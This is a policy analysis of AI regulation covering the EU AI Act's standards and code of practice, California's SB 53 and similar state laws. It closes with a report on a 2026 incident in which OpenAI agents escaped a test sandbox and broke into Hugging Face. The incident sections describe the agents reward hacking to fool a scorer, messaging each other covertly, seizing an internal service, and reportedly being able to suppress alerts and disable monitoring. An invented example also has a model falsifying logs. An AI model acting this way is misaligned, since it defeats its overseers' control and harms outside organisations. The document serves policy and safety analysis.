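*Harmonised standards* are meant to supply these details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on them describes the process. The Commission sends Europe's standards bodies a request listing the legal requirements to cover. Two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the drafts in a joint committee, JTC 21, whose experts come from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. The Commission then checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied,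 lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

Companies do not have to follow a listed standard, but if one does, authorities must presume that it has met the requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case. For most of the sensitive purposes, the company assesses its own product, and only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. The developer of a hiring tool can therefore follow the standards and declare for itself that its product complies.

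### Late standards and the postponement

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final. Progress was slow. The draft cybersecurity standard went out for comment in May 2026, more than eight months late, and is due to be published in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282*.

In October 2025 the standards bodies agreed on a shortcut. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if national members approve a draft at the comment stage, the bodies can skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. The standard on quality management, meaning a company's internal procedures for complying with the Act, came out on 12 July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management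 system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. By then, more than three years had passed since the request, and ten weeks since the high-risk duties were originally due to begin.

The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reported that the Commission was not considering this. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the duties instead.

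The result was the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive purposes and to 2 August 2028 for products. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the change to delays in standards, guidance and the national authorities that would supervise companies. It states that these delays made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected, and that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. It also states that the changes should not reduce the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

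Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national office would act as their contact point. The deadline had been August 2025. This delay was not an engineering problem, and even with every standard finished, many countries might have had nobody ready to enforce the law.

The argument about costs is reasonable. A small company that built its hiring tool around its own reading of "appropriately accurate" might have to rebuild it if the standard required something else. But this risk is much greater for some duties than for others. Tech Jacks Solutions, which publishes compliance advice, argued before the postponement that companies could already assess their own risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, and that standards mattered more for accuracy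 and robustness. It wrongly expected the August deadline to hold, but the distinction is sound. Lawmakers could have delayed only the duties that needed a measurement nobody had agreed on, but they delayed the whole set. For another 16 months, a rejected job applicant therefore cannot count on the Act's requirement that a person be able to oversee the software.

A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply can generally keep selling the same type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. Developers revise AI products so often that many products will lose this exemption quickly, but the exemption also gives developers a reason to describe their revisions as minor.

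The Commission originally proposed that the start of the duties depend on when the standards were ready, with the dates in 2027 and 2028 as the latest possible start dates. That would have given the people who draft the standards, some of whom work for companies the law covers, some control over when the duties began. Parliament and the member states fixed the dates instead. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or lawmakers will have to postpone the duties a second time.

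### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 without harmonised standards in place. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Under Article 55, developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

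A *code of practice*, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, among them Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*. More than a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups commented on the drafts. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and its main requirements for a developer are to:

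- write a safety framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office;
- examine at least four dangers, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation;
- give the AI Office a report on each model that explains why its risks are acceptable;
- let independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available;
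- send a first report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

This is closer to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation than a purely voluntary safety framework is, because a public authority sees the company's rules and can question them. But it lacks one of his main elements, because the AI Office does not have to approve a framework before the company releases a model under it. The company also decides how much risk is acceptable.

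OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still meet the Act's obligations in another way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies, but the code does not create a presumption of compliance as a harmonised standard does, so the AI Office can challenge a signatory more easily than a company that follows such a standard. The main advantage of signing may be less scrutiny, since the Commission indicated that companies that did not sign could expect more, according to Euronews (2025). The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve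 the code through a formal legal act, which could have extended the code to every developer.

### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office has since been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The higher figure is the limit, so a developer with annual sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A Commission spokesperson pointed out in September that, in extreme cases, the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) observed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

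In those incidents over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI case from a company blog post.

On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information to several developers. By October it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*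 (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

The Office may not have the legal power to punish either incident, because the Act exempts research and both occurred during testing. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover them, but people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption made sense when a model could harm only the laboratory testing it, but it makes less sense for a model that can attack outsiders before release.

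The absence of a fine after four months does not show that enforcement is weak. The case about X's blue check marks took two years, and a regulator following Ayres and Braithwaite would begin with questions. The requests have already shown one advantage of legal power, because the Office could insist on more when the voluntary documents did not satisfy it.

It is less clear whether the AI Office can check the answers it receives. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act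 rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Both will help, but neither replaces the access to a model's internals that Seth and Sankarapu found outside testers usually lack.

The Act also lets the Office make a company's promises enforceable. Under the Omnibus, a company under investigation over an AI system, such as a chatbot built on its own model, can offer commitments. If the Office accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case. The company can then be fined for breaking them. A similar rule applies to models with systemic risk. Binding commitments would remedy the main weakness of voluntary frameworks, provided the Office rejects any that are too vague to enforce.

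### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50 of the Act requires developers to mark the images, sound, video and text their systems produce as AI-generated in a machine-readable form, and requires organisations that publish deepfakes to label them visibly. The rules have applied since 2 August 2026, except that developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. The marks must be effective, robust and interoperable as far as is technically feasible, so the duty becomes stricter as techniques improve.

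OpenAI uses two techniques, according to Gao. One is a content credential, a signed record attached to the file that shows which tool made it. The record can hold a lot of detail, but a screenshot of the content won't include it. The other is SynthID, Google's watermark, which hides a pattern in the content itself. A watermark is more likely to survive copying, but heavy editing can damage it, and only someone with the right detector can read it.

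Suppose a social network hosts 1,000 pictures, of which 400 are AI-made. Tools that add marks produced 90% of those 400, 80% of the marks survive editing, and the network has detectors for half of them. If these proportions are independent, the network recognises

400 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 144 pictures.

It misses the other 256, which make up 30% of the 856 pictures without a label. If every developer used a watermark that the network could read, it would recognise 288, and the share of AI-made pictures among the unlabelled ones would fall to 16%, even without a better watermark. One developer cannot achieve this alone, nor would a law that let each company choose a private technique.

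More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code of practice on marking, and OpenAI's use of a rival's watermark suggests some convergence. But people who want to deceive can choose a tool that adds no marks, or remove the marking step from an open-weight model. Article 50 will therefore do more to help honest publishers show where a picture came from than to catch determined forgers. If viewers come to assume that unlabelled pictures are genuine, the labels could make forgers' work easier.

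### Who writes the rules

Critics object that this system lets companies write their own rules, and for the high-risk standards the objection has some merit. Unpublished drafts are confidential, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). National standards bodies vote on the drafts. Seventeen outside organisations, including trade unions and consumer groups, can comment, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. But an organisation that can only comment has little power when the drafters disagree with it. The shortcut of October 2025 weakens its position further, because the drafters can leave its objections for the next version. One organisation questioned the Commission about the transparency of the process and the mix of experts on JTC 21, and later complained to the European Ombudsman.

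Money also affects who can take part. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years. The Commission supports experts through a programme that covers all digital standards, not only AI. It has given about €7 million to more than 900 experts, an average of less than €8,000 each.

The usual argument for involving companies in writing standards is that only they know how their systems work, and for many questions this is true. Someone who has built a hiring tool knows how it fails, which data are missing and which tests a developer could pass without improving the product. A standard written without such people would probably be unworkable or easy to game. Braithwaite's comparison of company and government inspectors also supports this view.

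But a method for measuring error doesn't determine how much error is acceptable. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 5% of qualified men and 8% of qualified women. Engineers can say how reliable those figures are and what narrowing the gap would require. Whether the gap is tolerable is a question of fairness, and engineers have no better claim to answer it than the applicants do. By requiring "appropriate" accuracy and leaving the rest to standards, the Act risks handing that decision to JTC 21. A standard that only prescribes procedures, as the one on quality management does, would set no limit on error, like the chemical industry's codes.

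The code of practice for general-purpose models shows that companies don't have to write the rules themselves. Independent experts wrote it, companies contributed their knowledge through comments, and most of the leading developers signed it. But the experts let each developer set its own acceptable level of risk, perhaps because nobody can measure catastrophic risk precisely enough to put a limit in a rule. People can count the errors in hiring, credit and exams, so lawmakers have less excuse for leaving others to set the limits there.

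## California's SB 53: a law built on companies' own safety frameworks

California also lets each developer decide how much risk to accept, but the state can fine large developers that break their own rules. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, about three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Companies write the details themselves, so the law didn't have to wait for technical standards, as Europe's rules for high-risk AI did.

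### Who has to do what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a *large* frontier developer and must:

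- publish a safety framework and comply with it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside testers took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses;
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
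- give staff who manage these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish them for warning managers or the authorities.

Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but they don't have to write a safety framework. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has hardly any sales could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without having a framework. The Legislature wanted to spare smaller companies the burden, and acknowledged that it might need another law for them later.

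SB 53's duty to report on internal use covers activity that may fall outside the EU's AI Act, which exempts research. The duty matters because developers now use their own models to write code and run experiments, and a model doing that work could interfere with the company's monitoring before any customer has used it.

The law addresses *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Grok's millions of sexualised images would not qualify.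 The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so it offers little help to a developer in a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon.

Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in 26 minutes. The EU could fine a company of that size around 600 times as much. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a long breach might cost several million dollars. For the largest developers, the bad publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

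### Which incidents count

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The examples here are invented.

| Critical safety incident | An example | A similar event that would not count under that heading |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury | A gang steals a model and uses it to shut down a hospital, and a patient dies | A spy agency steals the same model and nobody is hurt |
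| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | A model helps a group make a nerve agent that kills 60 people | A model attacks a company on its own and does $50 million of damage |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | A runaway model disables an ambulance service and someone dies | A model runs outside its developer's control for a week and nobody is hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | A model at work on the company's code falsifies logs to hide that it has disabled a monitor | The model does this in a test designed to tempt it |

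Only the fourth kind can be reported before anyone has been harmed. This is a serious weakness in a law meant to produce evidence, because near misses are far more common than disasters and can help people learn to prevent them. In August 2026, the state's emergency office decided that even a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

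The definition was originally broader. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that late amendments weakened incident reporting and other provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The chapter on whistleblowers still uses a slightly broader definition, which includes thefts of model weights that cause only property damage.

The public will learn little from the reports that companies do file. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the emergency office will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The summary may be very short, since there are only a handful of developers and perhaps no incidents to report. Because it is anonymised, outsiders will not be able to use it to compare companies, as King and Lenox did using data on chemical emissions.

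### Trust but verify

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill. The report's principle was "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say that lawmakers face an *evidence dilemma*. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to address this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own precautions while requiring them to disclose the evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

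A good argument for starting with disclosure is that in 2025 nobody knew which tests best predicted whether a model would be dangerous, so a statute that prescribed one would probably have prescribed the wrong one. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* similarly argues for gathering evidence without holding back a valuable technology. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic endorsed the bill, although it would have preferred a federal law.

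SB 53 develops the trust half of the principle much more fully than the verification half. The law creates no inspectors and requires no outside audit. The state learns about risks mainly from the company's framework, model reports, summaries of internal risk and incident reports. The law prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, but the state needs another source of information to discover that a statement is false.

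Whistleblowers are the most important such source, and the law strongly protects those it covers. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) traces this restriction to late amendments.

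Suppose an engineer who maintains a company's servers notices that a model has been accessing systems it should not. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she has reason to think the company is breaking a law. It may not protect her if the conduct is dangerous but legal, and SB 53 leaves much dangerous conduct legal as long as the company's framework permits it. A member of the safety team would have full protection when reporting the same danger, but might never have noticed it.

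Verification also requires expert staff, and the state and the companies recruit them from the same small group. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

Singer and colleagues identify three early choices that will shape how the law works: which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents. They recommend that California build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They regard SB 53 as a first step and support it because of the evidence it will generate, which makes its narrow definition of an incident harder to defend.

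### A promise that the company can rewrite

A framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the precautions to be taken at those thresholds, the use of outside testers and the security of unreleased weights. The law requires the company to describe its approach to each topic but sets no minimum standard. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, developers would have to state "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company that never uses outside testers could comply by saying so in its framework.

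This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. One developer might promise to monitor every dangerous model in real time, while another promises "mitigations proportionate to the risk". If both then released a dangerous model with no real-time monitoring, the state could fine the first but would struggle to prove that the second had broken its framework. The company with the clearer promise therefore runs the greater legal risk, although outsiders can learn more from its framework.

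Companies can also change what they have promised. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need permission, and the law sets no standard for the justification. If a framework required a month of outside testing and a rival launched a better model, the developer could cut the testing to a week, release its own model and, on a plain reading of the text, explain the change afterwards. Developers do revise their frameworks, sometimes in response to competitors.

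Companies need some freedom to amend their frameworks. A company that finds one of its tests useless should replace it quickly, and companies would make very few promises if they could never weaken them. A reasonable compromise would let stricter rules take effect immediately but require a company to publish any weaker ones a month before relying on them. Critics, customers and legislators could then object before the weaker rules took effect.

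Even without that change, SB 53 improves on a purely voluntary framework because a large developer must now follow its framework or change it publicly. The law penalizes a company for breaking its own rules, but it leaves out the agency that would approve those rules under Braithwaite's model.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over how to read one of these frameworks began within weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached it, but applied the label as a precaution.

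The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then broken its framework, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The group argued that the High label required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, acknowledges that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal use of a model with High cyber capability required these safeguards. The company said it had meant to require them only when such capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex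 lacked that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

The case could depend on what the framework's wording means. OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company, but only after the fact, and it concedes in the system card that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI probably broke it.

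If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for that, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The evidence in the system card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 simulated attacks, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and federal testers saw it reach new results after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Improved autonomy also doesn't show that a model could escape or sabotage research undetected. To fine OpenAI on this ground, the state would have to prove that the model had an ability nobody could yet measure well.

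A judge might also struggle with the wording of OpenAI's safety framework, which has features of both a contract and a penal rule because OpenAI wrote it and might be punished under SB 53 for breaking it. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they tend to read an unclear penal rule in favour of the person facing punishment, which would favour OpenAI.

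The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the complaint did not settle which reading was correct. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was still unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law lets companies choose their own plan and change it as needed. If OpenAI had amended the framework, it would at least have had to tell the public what it changed and why.

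The case also supports the argument for disclosure. A small outside group found the possible violation by comparing documents OpenAI had published. But it could not examine the model or OpenAI's internal systems, so it could not settle the factual question.

### What New York and Illinois add

SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, both of which take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act also covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

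The shorter deadline helps when officials can still limit the damage. If a stolen model is being used to attack hospitals, a warning on the third day may protect many hospitals that would be hit by the fifteenth. But a deadline is only useful for events the company has to report. New York has also opened a register of large developers, so the state will have a list of the companies that say the law covers them. California's law largely leaves each company to work out whether it has passed the thresholds.

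The Illinois law, SB 315, goes further than SB 53 on verification. From 2028, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with enough access could have examined OpenAI's internal monitoring, which the Midas Project could not. The value of the Illinois audits will depend largely on how much access auditors get and whether they can do more than check paperwork. In the chemical industry, outside certification of Responsible Care had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents.

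California has so far made audits optional. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two recent laws. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations that assess AI systems. A company that volunteers for an assessment can cite it in its defence if someone later sues over harm, although the assessment doesn't guarantee a win. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of making audits mandatory.

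Neither the faster deadline nor the annual audit stops a company from promising too little. An auditor who checks a developer against a weak framework can truthfully report that it complied. To close that gap, someone other than the company must set a minimum standard, which California is now considering. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards for every AI company, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and widen incident reporting. The state would also be able to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

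Shutdown powers would answer an objection from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that a government might learn from a company's disclosures that a catastrophe was imminent and have no authority to act. State-set standards would be harder to deliver because someone has to write them, and Europe's standards bodies were late even with more than three years to do so. The recommendations also need legislation, which in California usually takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed it up.

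### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Several of these ideas were in SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to an earlier California State Assembly analysis, the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down any model under their control. The analysis stressed that open-weight models would not have a kill switch once people had downloaded them.

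Eight of California's members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto the bill, calling its concerns "hypothetical". *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations. Wiener then wrote SB 53 as a compromise, without the earlier bill's audits or shutdown requirement. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom, alarmed by incidents in which AI agents had acted out of control, revived parts of the vetoed bill by executive order in September 2026.

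A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. This guess is plausible, since Illinois won't require audits until 2028 and California still doesn't require them. Calvin argues that the bill would have let the state start working out how to audit developers before the incidents of 2026. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has since called for strengthening SB 53.

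The case for the veto was better in 2024 than it looks now, because few people then knew how to audit a frontier developer, and a rushed requirement might have produced certificates that meant little. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, say they don't regret opposing it, and Khanna argues that the federal government should regulate AI instead. But auditors learn by auditing, so delaying audits also delays the experience that would make them useful. California could have required modest audits and raised the standard later, as it now proposes to do with SB 53.

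Wiener also believes that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI break-in of summer 2026, though he wrote the bill and is not a neutral judge of it. Auditors could have examined how OpenAI isolated its tests during an annual audit, but they would have had to find the weakness the agents used before the agents did. The ability to shut down a model helps only once someone notices that it has escaped.

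## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and copied some internal data and private code. Nobody had told them to escape or to break into Hugging Face.

Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from OpenAI, chiefly from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report published the same day. Both contain damaging admissions, which are believable because OpenAI had little reason to invent them. Their claims about how well OpenAI's other safeguards would have worked rest mainly on the company's own experiments.

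### Safeguards missing from the test

A developer has good reason to switch off some protections when it measures what a model can do. Suppose a model can complete 70 of 100 practice attacks, and a misuse filter blocks 60 of those 70. With the filter on, the model scores 10, which is useless for predicting what someone could do with a stolen copy or a jailbreak. The company would also be choosing its safeguards based on a score that those safeguards had already lowered. OpenAI therefore ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products, and with models that refused fewer such requests than usual.

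This argument is sound for filters and refusals, but the test lacked other protections too.

| Protection in OpenAI's products | In the July test | Would it have distorted the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous cyber requests | Off | Yes, because the test consists of such requests |
| Instructions that tell the model to stay within its task | A lighter, generic version | Probably not, if they ruled out only attacks outside the test |
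| A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen | Absent | Probably not, if it stopped only actions outside the test |
| A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and alerts staff | Absent | No, because it only watches |

OpenAI already used the fourth protection, called *chain-of-thought monitoring*, on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but had not extended it to these tests. Without it, the isolation of the test environment was almost the only barrier between the models and the internet. That isolation failed, although OpenAI had checked it beforehand.

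After the incident, OpenAI tested the missing protections on the same kind of task. Together, the product instructions and the software that normally surrounds the model made attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the samples OpenAI checked. OpenAI's current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

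These results probably overstate how well OpenAI's monitoring works. OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so good performance on that incident is weak evidence of how it would perform in the next one. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. But even a monitor that performed much worse than OpenAI estimates would have been better than none.

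The models' training was also at fault. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded them for cheating on tasks by exploiting the systems around them. The test gave them a reason to cheat, because its 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task looks broken. Outside researchers told Axios that stronger security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

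### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before the break-in:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with others, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
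- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had also taken control of it. They revoked the agents' access and rebuilt the service, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.
- On 7 July, the tests resumed.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own models were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

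The alert of 27 June is the most instructive of these warnings because the technical safeguards worked. A tool detected the activity and people found the source, but nobody stopped the test. Two bodies oversee safety at OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, judges whether safeguards are adequate and advises the company's leadership. Above it is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to OpenAI, on-call staff made the June decision. The company has since promised clearer rules about which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a run, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear.

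Experts also questioned whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports their view that the models may have reached a risk category at which the framework required a pause in development. The experts could not test the models. OpenAI decides which category a model belongs in, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

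### What staff said

Some people at OpenAI had anticipated this kind of danger. Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, told KQED that one focus of the job had been what would happen when models became good enough to cheat by hacking the infrastructure around them. Herbert-Voss called this "a really difficult problem to defend against" and gave it as one reason for leaving OpenAI (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

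A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development (Axios, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). The letter was about the direction of the whole industry, so it isn't evidence that anyone warned managers about this particular test.

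According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave the team's work on catastrophic risks to other groups. Such a change can bring safety staff closer to the engineers who build the models, but it can also leave nobody whose main job is to object.

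### An outside review with limits

OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved. Three researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and described the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and METR called this an excellent precedent.

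With this access, the reviewers found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test answers, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to convince the automatic scorer that they had earned them honestly. Many news reports had instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive.

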